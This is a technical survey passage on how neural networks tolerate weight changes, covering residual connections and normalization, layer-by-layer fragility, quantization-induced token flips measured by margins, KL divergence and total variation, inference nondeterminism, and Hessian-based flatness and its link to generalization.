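Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention step that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. A residual connection adds the result of each step to its input, so x becomes x + f(x). Any disturbance in x passes through unchanged, and f adds its own response to it. If that response is a tenth the size of the disturbance and at right angles to it, the disturbance grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005, at each step and by about 1.28 over 50 steps. In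 50 layers without residual connections, each with a gain of 0.1, the disturbance would shrink to 10⁻⁵⁰ of its original size.

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) analyses how disturbances pass through random networks with residual connections. With these connections, a disturbance grows or decays at a slower, often polynomial, rate instead of exponentially. It is also less likely to disappear, because it has a direct route to the output.

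Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. If a weight change only makes a layer's output 5% larger, normalization directly afterwards removes the change. A change in the output's direction survives, and its size after normalization depends on how large it was relative to the original output. The same change therefore has a larger effect when the original output is small.

Where the network normalizes makes a large difference. The original transformer design, called Post-LN, normalizes after each addition. The later Pre-LN design normalizes only the input to f, not the running total. *ResiDual* (2023) explains that the total then keeps growing, and later blocks contribute little to its variance.

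*Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) estimates how far the output of an untrained transformer moves when all its weights change slightly. The shift is proportional to a sum over all blocks, where each block contributes its share of the variance in the sum of its input and output. Suppose a model has 50 blocks whose outputs are equally large and unrelated. In a Pre-LN model, block i has a share of 1/i, and the shares add up to about 4.5. In a Post-LN model, each block has a share of about one half, and the shares add up to 25. In the paper's measurements, the shift was several orders of magnitude larger in Post-LN models than in Pre-LN models.

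### Early layers of image networks

Two 2017 studies of image classifiers found that changes to the first layers matter most. If every layer damped disturbances, those changes would matter least, as in Langdon's programs.

In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured accuracy. Noise of size 0.25 in the first layer lowered accuracy by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same noise in the fifth layer lowered it by barely 0.02.

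Raghu and colleagues explain this by the disturbance growing as it passes through the remaining layers. As separate evidence, they moved the input along a curve between two images and measured the length of the resulting path in each layer. This disturbs inputs instead of weights, but both kinds of disturbance pass through the same later layers. The path's length did not grow exponentially with depth before training, but began to as training enlarged the weights. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a group of inputs, reduced the growth.

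Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested two larger classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, on ImageNet photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. They changed one layer at a time, with three to five random repetitions. AlexNet's accuracy was 0.791 before any change. The table shows its accuracy after they set half of one layer's weights to zero.

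| Layer | Number of weights | Accuracy with half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 34,848 | 0.269 |
| Convolutional 2 | 307,200 | 0.607 |
| Convolutional 3 | 884,736 | at least 0.708 |
| Convolutional 4 | 663,552 | at least 0.708 |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,368 | at least 0.708 |

Cheney and colleagues also added noise to every weight in a layer, scaled to the spread of that layer's weights. Even noise as large as the typical weight reduced accuracy by less than 6% when added to any layer after the second. Noise in earlier convolutional layers generally reduced accuracy more.

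The number of layers after the altered one cannot fully explain the damage, as Cheney and colleagues observe. If it did, the damage would keep falling from the third layer to the fifth, but it levelled off. In VGG-16, the second layer was unexpectedly robust and lost only 3.6% under noise as large as its typical weight. Cheney and colleagues suggest that redundancy also contributes. Units in higher layers combine many overlapping features and can do without some of them, while the first layer receives only raw pixels. AlexNet's first layer also has far fewer weights than the others.

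Training can be designed to create redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off random units at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any single one. AlexNet was trained with dropout in its first two fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional layers. Removing 80% of the weights in those two layers reduced the network's performance by less than 5%.

These perturbations were much larger than ordinary rounding. They rank the layers by fragility, but give little indication of how much accuracy the network would lose from a 1% change.

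### Layer by layer in transformers

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues found a similar order in DistilBERT, a small transformer with six blocks and about 65 million parameters. The model had learned to find names of people, places and organizations in text. The researchers separately altered the layer that encodes word positions, two layers in the first block, two in the last block and the output layer. The changes included pruning, random noise and binarization, which keeps only the sign of each weight. The earliest layers were the least robust, while binarizing the deepest layers hardly affected the results.

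A layer's fragility also depends partly on the distinctions that the network has to make. The same group trained tiny networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Networks that separated 0 from 7 remained quite accurate after binarization, but those that separated 7 from 9 fell to chance.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied larger models, testing disturbed inputs and changed weights separately. They first added typing errors and similar noise to the input of five language models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. At every layer they compared the direction of the hidden state, the list of numbers passed to the next layer, with and without the errors. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2, between 21% and 60% of the initial difference disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the difference grew with depth and almost none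 of it disappeared, except when the errors were words that sound alike. Among Qwen models, the ratio of late to early differences rose from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion.

These results do not show how a weight change would affect the models. A language model's training text contains many misspelled words, and the model can learn to correct them, but ordinary training does not expose it to errors in its own weights.

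Labiosa and colleagues changed the weights with adapters, small trained additions to the weights of a few neighbouring layers. On clean text, the hidden states were identical up to the adapted layers and differed in every layer after them. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters, partly because more layers came after them. The adapters were supposed to improve answers to mathematics problems with errors in the text, but most reduced accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points.

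| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Next five | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Last | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Changes to the last layers again reduced accuracy the least. Changes to the first five layers did not reduce it the most, even where they caused the largest internal difference, so internal change is an unreliable guide to lost accuracy. Adapters are trained changes whose size can vary with location, so this experiment does not measure how a layer responds to a fixed amount of noise.

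Answer length also mattered. The models wrote out their reasoning on the mathematics problems, and each changed token could affect the next. On multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, the largest reliable loss was 1.8 points.

### Removing a whole layer

Removing a layer, the largest change one can make to it, destroys a plain network's accuracy if nothing bypasses the layer. When Cheney and colleagues set all the weights in any one AlexNet layer to zero, accuracy fell to 0.005, the level of guessing.

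Deleting a block from a residual network replaces x + f(x) with x, so later blocks still receive the running total minus one contribution. In a Pre-LN language model with 50 equally large, unrelated contributions, deleting the last block removes about 2% of the total's variance, while deleting the second removes half of the variance that the third block would have received. This explains how a language model can tolerate the loss of a late block, and why early blocks should be harder to remove.

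The result for DistilBERT fits this account. Jankowski and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of single layers, which destroys almost everything a layer has learned. This had reduced their small plain networks to chance accuracy, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well. The researchers attribute this to the residual connections, which carry the signal past the damaged weights.

A block that adds only 2% of the variance can still be important, because that 2% may lie in the direction that separates the two highest logits. A model may therefore work without one block on most inputs but fail on those where that block's contribution determines the answer.

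### When depth damps a change and when it amplifies it

A weight change has less effect on the output when later layers shrink the disturbance it causes relative to the signal. This happens with small weights, inactive ReLUs, tanh units near their limits, and redundant units whose random errors average out. The effect grows when later layers enlarge small differences while the signal keeps its size, and training can push a network in this direction. Residual connections and normalization keep the gain closer to 1, so neither the shrinking nor the growth becomes extreme.

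Quantization disturbs every layer at once, and the gain determines which layers contribute most to the output error. Suppose each of 50 plain layers adds an independent disturbance equal to 1% of the signal. If the gain relative to the signal is 0.9, the total disturbance at the output is 2.3%, and the last five layers account for 65% of its squared size. If the gain is 1, the total is 7%, and all layers contribute equally. If the gain is 1.1, the first-order estimate is 256%, with 61% of the squared size from the first five layers. A disturbance that large is outside the range where the estimate holds, and the output would bear little resemblance to the original.

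A residual network can do better than any of these. If its blocks make independent contributions, each with an error of 1%, the total also has an error of 1%, however many blocks there are. This holds only if later blocks do not amplify the errors they receive.

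## When changed scores become changed answers

A weight change shifts the logits unless later layers cancel its effect. Choosing the top answer discards most of that shift, because only the order of the scores matters. The number of changed answers therefore depends on both how far the scores move and how many inputs have a small gap between their top two scores.

### The margin as a threshold

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the top answer, so only relative changes in the scores matter. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the top answer changes if and only if another answer's score gains more on it than the original gap between them. The top answer therefore can't change if its margin over the runner-up is more than twice the largest change in any logit.

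In the small network worked by hand, the margin on input (1, 1) equals the output of unit b, which is 1.5. The first weight of b would have to fall from 0.5 to −1 for the two answers to tie.

Margins between logits are measured in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the top answer is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the runner-up, and at 0.2 nat it is 1.22 times as probable.

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and compared the rounded copy's top token with the original's at 12,407 positions. It then looked only at positions where the rounded copy had a margin of at least 2 nats.

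| Bits per weight | Flips, all positions | Positions with a margin of 2 or more | Flips among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 63.6% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 64.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19.1% | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 15.8% | 45.4% |

At 6 bits or more, answers with a margin of 2 nats almost never changed. At 3 bits, rounding distorted the scores so much that even a clear lead did little to keep an answer from changing.

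### Estimating the flip rate

The density of margins at zero, written ρ, is the share of positions with a margin close to zero, per nat of margin. If ρ is 0.1 per nat and stays roughly constant over a short range, about 2% of positions have a margin below 0.2 nat. Suppose a weight change raises the margin by 0.2 nat at half the positions and lowers it by 0.2 nat at the other half. An answer flips only if its margin was below 0.2 nat and moved down. This happens at half of the 2%, so about 1% of the answers flip.

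Real movements vary in size. A downward movement of size d flips a share ρ·d of the positions where it occurs, and averaging over all movements gives the approximation that Felicio derives:

flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ · E|Δg|

Here Δg is the movement of the margin and E|Δg| is its average size. With ρ = 0.1 and an average movement of 0.2, this is again 1%. A density of 0.1 is realistic, since Felicio estimated 0.097 for the model Gemma-3-4B. Felicio had to compute the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic to get that figure, because bf16 logits lie on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nat, so no margin can fall between zero and the first step.

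The approximation assumes that margins move down as often as up, that how far they move doesn't depend on the margin, and that they move little enough for the density to stay constant. Felicio checked the first assumption in 372 altered models. In the median model, 50.4% of positions with a margin below 1 nat moved towards a tie. The measured flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the kind of text. Two errors in the prediction partly cancel. The formula predicts too many flips because the density falls as margins grow, but it also leaves out flips in which a third token overtakes the top two, which made up about 13% of the total.

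A separate experiment supports the idea that flips increase in proportion to how far margins move. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) kept another small model's weights fixed and ran the same text once by itself and once in a batch of 32, so that only rounding differed. Margins typically moved eight times as far in bf16 as in fp16, a 16-bit format with three more bits for the fraction. Across 32,640 positions, there were 45 flips in fp16 and 320 in bf16, about seven times as many. In 32-bit arithmetic, the movements were nearly 900 times smaller than in fp16, and no answer flipped.

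They also tried to reduce the flips by training the model to widen its margins. This cut flips by 35% on grade-school mathematics problems but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

The share of answers that change also varies with the task. When Dutta and colleagues applied one 4-bit quantization method to several models, 8–16% of answers changed on MMLU, a hard multiple-choice test, and 3–6% changed on PIQA, an easier one. Answers were most likely to change where the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

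### Why flips follow total variation and the square root of KL divergence

Doubling a small weight change roughly doubles the movement of the margins, and so the number of flips. Total variation also doubles, because it sums changes in probability that are proportional to the logit shifts. KL divergence quadruples, because it has a minimum where the two distributions are equal. Its slope there is zero, so it grows with the square of the change. It is approximately half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the original probabilities.

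The simplest case is two answers tied at 50% each:

| Movement of the margin (nats) | Total variation | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0012 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.0199 | 0.141 |

The number of changed tokens should therefore grow in proportion to total variation and to the square root of KL divergence. If a new method reduces KL fourfold, it should only cut the number of changed tokens by about half.

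For total variation, the constant of proportionality should be close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete and margins have the same density ρ everywhere. If the margin is g, the leading token has probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and a small change Δg in the margin shifts σ(g)·σ(−g)·|Δg| of probability from one token to the other. The factor σ(g)·σ(−g) is 0.25 at a tie and approaches zero for large margins. Its integral over all margins from zero upwards is ½, so average total variation is ½ · ρ · E|Δg|, the same expression as the flip rate.

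Real models break both conditions, with opposite effects on the ratio of total variation to flips. Large margins are rarer than a constant density implies, which lowers the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises it. Felicio found that a flatter output distribution strengthens both effects, so they largely offset each other.

KL divergence has no such fixed conversion, because reports average it over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose two texts have an average KL of 0.01. In one, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the square roots average 0.1. In the other, a tenth of the tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have zero, so the square roots average only 0.03. The same reported KL implies about a third as many flips in the second text. Mathematical solutions are close to this second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few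 carry most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly.

### Tests on 802 altered models

Felicio measured these relationships in 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on five collections of text. The alterations were of nine kinds:

- three ways of quantizing weights, two of which use sample text to decide how to round
- three ways of pruning
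- rounding of the key-value cache
- removal of whole layers
- random Gaussian noise on the weights

Both versions read the same text at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing, so an early flip could not affect later ones.

The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. The conversion factor for the square root of KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts. Within a single model, changing the text changed the conversion factor 1.6- to 2.6-fold.

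The choice between KL and total variation matters most when someone compares figures from different reports. One comparison used pairs of altered models that came from different original models and texts and had flip rates at least 10% apart. The model with the lower KL had more flips in 11% of these pairs, while the model with the lower total variation had more flips in about 1%. When both altered models came from the same original model and text, KL gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs, so it remains a good way to rank methods within a single study.

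Felicio then set predictions in advance and tested them on computer code, which the main study had not included. Flips again grew roughly as the square root of KL in all eight models tested, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. But three finer predictions about KL failed in at least half of the models. The main one, that all kinds of alteration to a given model would share one conversion curve to within 5.5%, failed in all eight. Pruned models had more flips than expected from their KL, because pruning spread its divergence more evenly over the tokens.

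A second set of advance predictions covered three new models, including copies compressed with software in practical use. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within 0.89–1.29 for 37 of 38 such copies. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used total variation on one kind of text to predict flips on another, the median error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%, above the limit of 10%. The corresponding errors for KL were 34–53%.

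The comparison with random noise explains why such different alterations behave alike. For each method, Felicio measured how far margins moved relative to the square root of KL, and found figures between 0.915 and 1.005 times those for Gaussian noise on the same model. Ordinary compression therefore moves margins about as much as random noise that causes the same KL divergence, without particularly favouring a change of answer. The lowest figure, for layer removal, comes from only three combinations of model and text. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, which moves weights in directions chosen by training and could easily behave differently.

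The number of flips also does not determine how much accuracy changes. On mathematics problems, two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### When total variation misleads

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, repeated the test on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options instead of writing text. When they rounded its weights, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92, close to Felicio's figure. When they deleted layers, the median was 0.07.

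Deleting seven of the model's 28 layers cut its average confidence from 92% to 35% but left most of its choices unchanged. Dividing every logit by the same number greater than 1 has a similar effect. It can move a lot of probability from the leading answer to the others without changing their order, so total variation can be large even when no answer changes.

On unfamiliar questions from public benchmarks, by contrast, rounding caused 1.83 flips per unit of total variation. Laya's median margin was 0.7 nats on these questions, compared with 5.7 on the kinds it had trained on, and the same 4-bit rounding changed 21.4% of its answers instead of 4.3%. Khan and Tiwari suggest that the many near-ties made each unit of moved probability more likely to flip an answer, but they did not test this separately. A flip rate measured on familiar inputs can therefore greatly understate how often compression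 will change a model's answers on unfamiliar ones.

### From one flip to a different text

Generation is a second long chain of operations, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token independently has a probability f of flipping, the chance that all n tokens stay the same is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Flip rate per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
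| 0.1% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

With a flip rate of 1%, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token texts would be identical, and the first flip would come at the hundredth token on average.

Real flips are not fully independent. Khan and R counted 37 flips among 5,253 positions in mathematics text when they changed only the order of the arithmetic. If flips were independent, about 59% of 128-token replies would change at that rate. On other problems from the same collection, 41% did. Felicio also found that disagreements between two models cluster, which leaves more texts unchanged for the same average rate of disagreement.

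The text stays the same only if the top token stays the same at every step. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves by induction that two runs produce the same text as long as the top token's margin at every step is too large for the numerical error to close. After the first different token, the two runs have different inputs, so later differences no longer measure the numerical error alone.

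Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, observed this break directly by comparing the stored intermediate results of five language models in two runs of the same prompt, one in a batch and one with fixed arithmetic. The difference stayed low and flat until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. The text changed when an error of the usual size reversed a near-tie between candidate tokens, not because small errors had built up from token to token. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates.

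### Different texts from unchanged weights

Tokens can flip without any weight change. Chu and colleagues changed only the number of requests in a batch, and 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped at steps where the preceding text was still identical in both runs. Ordinary changes in server load can therefore cause a 1% flip rate.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test of Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, 1,000 requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All of them were the same for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 replies placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, these kernels took 42 seconds instead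 of 26.

Khan and R tested three other routine differences on Qwen3-0.6B: padding the prompt to a standard length, running four prompts together, and speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by checking several guessed tokens in one pass. Each changed between 60% and 69% of 128-token replies. Repeating the run under identical conditions changed none of 60 replies. The median margin over all positions was 3.12 nats, but all 296 first differences occurred at a margin of 0.375 nats or less, and 39% occurred at an exact tie.

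Switching between bf16 and fp16 has larger effects. Du and colleagues found that it changed the generated text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. In one 1.1-billion-parameter model, the error in the hidden state was about equally large whether or not the texts diverged. But the median margin was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 in comparable cases where they agreed.

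Since tokens are most likely to change when margins are small, a server can use fast arithmetic for most tokens and recompute only the doubtful ones. Chu and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B fully repeatable by rechecking 18.6% of its steps. Khan and R had less success with a similar scheme. When they recomputed doubtful tokens from intermediate results stored by the fast method, 58 of 100 replies still differed from those of a plain token-by-token run, compared with 61 without rechecking. Recomputing the stored results as well removed every difference, but took seven times as many passes through the model as the plain run.

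This numerical variation sets a baseline for comparing two versions of a model. In Khan and R's experiment, 8-bit rounding flipped 1.6% of tokens, while processing the same text in one pass with the original weights flipped 0.9%. A tester who compressed the weights and changed the batch size at the same time could easily blame the compression for flips that the new batch size caused.

### Why the final answer may survive

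A different text can still end in the same answer. Near-ties often involve interchangeable wordings. In one of Khan and R's cases, the first difference between the texts was a comma versus "and". The model also has the original question in its input, so it can reach the same conclusion through different steps. A grader checks only the final number, letter or test result.

In Khan and R's multiple-choice questions, 192 pairs of replies differed in wording but had an option named in each reply, and the option differed in only two of those pairs. On programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical code in bf16 and fp16 only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs both passed or both failed their tests on 97.6% of the problems.

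Small changes matter more in mathematics, because one wrong digit can spoil every later step. Digits were eight times more common among the flipped tokens than among tokens overall. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 41% of the solutions were identical and 58% reached the same final number. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a churn of 19% on the same problems, but its accuracy differed by only one point because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

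Models that reason at length have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran competition mathematics problems in bf16 on different hardware. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's replies to the same problem varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

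## How flatness is measured, and which directions of weight change do damage

Flip rates depend on which inputs a tester runs and how close the model's top two scores are on those inputs. The loss also measures the harm from a weight change, and it changes whenever the probability of a correct answer changes, even if the top answer doesn't flip. If we picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, a trained network sits near the bottom of a valley. Most valleys are flat in some directions and sharp in others, so the damage depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size.

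### The second-order expansion

For a small weight change Δ, the new loss is approximately

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. Long training makes the gradient small, so Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the middle term and write the rise in loss as

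½ ‖Δ‖² · κ(Δ), where κ(Δ) = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

‖Δ‖ is the length of the weight change, and κ is the curvature of the loss in its direction. Doubling ‖Δ‖ in the same direction quadruples the damage.

Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The products of the noise on two different weights average to zero, and the square of the noise on each weight averages σ², so the expected rise in loss is ½σ²·Tr(H). The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The worst change of length ρ points along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and raises the loss by ½ρ²·λ_max.

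These two measures can rank networks differently. The table compares two networks with two weights each. The noise has σ = 0.1, and the length of the worst-case step is set to the typical length of the noise, 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14.

| Network | Curvatures | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Average rise under noise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

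Network A is flatter under random noise, but network B is flatter in the worst case.

The gap between the two measures can be much larger in models with more weights. For N weights, the worst step does λ_max / (Tr(H)/N) times as much damage as random noise of the same length. This ratio is the largest curvature divided by the average curvature. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its loss has a curvature of 1 in a thousand directions and 0 in the rest. The average curvature is then one millionth, so the worst step does a million times as much damage as noise. In practice, a step that harmful would leave the region where the expansion holds, but the ratio explains how a model can tolerate noise on every weight and still fail after a much smaller change in a high-curvature direction.

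### The same function with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α multiplies the output of that layer's ReLU by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels this factor.

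The smallest example has one weight in each layer, f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x). With a single training item of input 1 and target 1, and a loss of ½(f − 1)², any positive weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly. The trace of the Hessian at such a point is w₁² + w₂², which is also its largest eigenvalue. The trace is 2 when both weights equal 1, and 100.01 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, although both networks compute the same function. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight raises the loss by 0.0001 on average in the first network and by 0.005 in the second.

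Dinh and colleagues proved similar results for other definitions of flatness. One is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays below a given level. In a ReLU network, that volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers, because the region extends along all the rescaled copies, so it can't be used to compare minima. Another is the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum. Here they shrink the first layer until its weight vector has length ε. A step of length ε can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so counting sharp directions isn't a reliable measure of flatness either. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for a version that searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace.

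*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) shows that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed its Hessian eigenvalues but not its predictions. Similarly, if a layer normalizes its weights by dividing them by their overall length before using them, multiplying those weights by any positive number doesn't change the output.

The objection concerns flatness as an explanation of how well a network does on new data, which depends only on the function the network computes. The network with weights 10 and 0.1 is still more fragile to noise of a fixed size, because noise of 0.01 is 10% of its smaller weight. Rounding errors, however, can grow with the weights. If a quantization format sets its scale from the largest weight in each group, making all the weights ten times larger also makes the errors ten times larger. The rescaled network would then have the same relative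 errors and the same outputs after rounding as the original. A measure based on fixed-size noise can therefore rank two networks wrongly for quantization.

### Measures that correct for scale

One correction makes the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size. Sharpness measured this way is called adaptive sharpness, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case and worst-case versions of it. In the average case, noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ| on weight i raises the loss by about ½σ² Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In the one-unit network, the sum is 2(w₁w₂)², which is 2 for both sets of weights.

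*Minimum sharpness* (2021) defines sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace among all rescaled copies of a network. Scaling the one-unit network by α gives a trace of α² + 1/α², which is smallest at α = 1. The paper derives a formula for this minimum that avoids searching through the copies or computing the full Hessian.

Relative flatness combines the curvature of a layer with the size of its weights. For the last layer and a single input, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes it as

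‖h‖² · Tr(WᵀP(p)W)

where h is the list of numbers entering the layer, W has one row of weights per answer, and P(p) is a table computed from the probabilities p. The trace in this formula is the variance of the rows of W, weighted by the probabilities of their answers. A larger value means a sharper network, despite the name.

Many researchers compute a simpler upper bound, ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σpₖ²), but Opazo found that it brings the original problem back in another form. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes ‖W‖² but not the variance of the rows. It also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because all the logits rise equally. With two answers and one input feature equal to 1, rows of 1 and −1 give ‖W‖² = 2, while rows of 11 and 9 give 202 with the same margin of 2. A common convention sets one answer's row to zero. Averaged over the choice of that answer, the resulting bound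 is twice the bound for rows centred on their mean. Opazo's remedy is to subtract the mean row before computing the bound.

The factor 1 − Σpₖ² shrinks as a network becomes more confident. With two possible answers, it falls from 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. A network can therefore look flat because it is confident, even if its answers are wrong.

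*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines a measure from the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues that also stays the same when layers are rescaled. The paper treats this property as necessary but not sufficient for a useful predictor of performance on new data. A measure can give the same value to networks that compute the same function and still rank networks that compute different functions badly.

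### Whether flat solutions do better on new data

A network generalizes if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Dinh and colleagues trace the idea that flat minima generalize better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The argument is that weights in a flat valley need less precision, so they can be described more briefly, and a solution with a short description is less likely to have fitted accidents of the training data. Later experiments made the idea popular. Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained on large batches tended to end in sharp minima and to generalize worse than networks trained on small batches, as Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) recount in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*.

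The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a valley with curvature λ, one step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 200. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most theoretical guarantees into two groups. Minima-stability bounds use this limit to bound the error on new data for all solutions flat enough to be stable. PAC-Bayesian bounds are based on how much random noise the weights tolerate.

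*A Modern Look* distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim that flatter models generalize better. In the strong version, sharpness and generalization are closely correlated, which would suggest a causal link. In the weak version, the flattest models generalize well, but sharp ones may too.

Results from image classifiers are mixed. Taleghani and colleagues derived an exact formula for relative flatness in the final block of convolutional networks, and found that this flatness correlated strongly with performance on new images. They also cite earlier work in which the largest eigenvalue was sometimes higher in networks that generalized better. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three types of classifier on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings, and tested whether measures taken beforehand predicted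 which networks would lose the most accuracy on test images. Sharpness was a promising predictor on ordinary test images. On images degraded by blur, noise or other changes, some sharpness measures were still among the best individual predictors, but the best family of measures depended on the type of network.

Correlations can't show whether flatness causes good generalization. Harwani (2026) tested this directly in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* using grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training items but does poorly on all others, and only much later learns the general rule. Small transformers learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113, training on 30% of the possible pairs.

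Some runs used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Other runs used weight decay, with or without SAM. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The 180 runs with SAM alone, which covered nine values of ρ, produced the flattest networks, but none of them learned the rule. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99% learned it.

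The table gives averages for the one-layer transformer with remainders after division by 113.

| Training | Runs that learned the rule | Accuracy on new pairs | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 |
| SAM alone (ρ = 0.01) | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0007 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 |

The networks that learned the rule were on average about 80 times as sharp as those trained with SAM alone. Dividing the eigenvalue by the squared length of the weights leaves a similar ratio. Differences in confidence may explain part of the gap. Cross-entropy curvature in the last layer shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and weight decay works against this by limiting the size of the logits.

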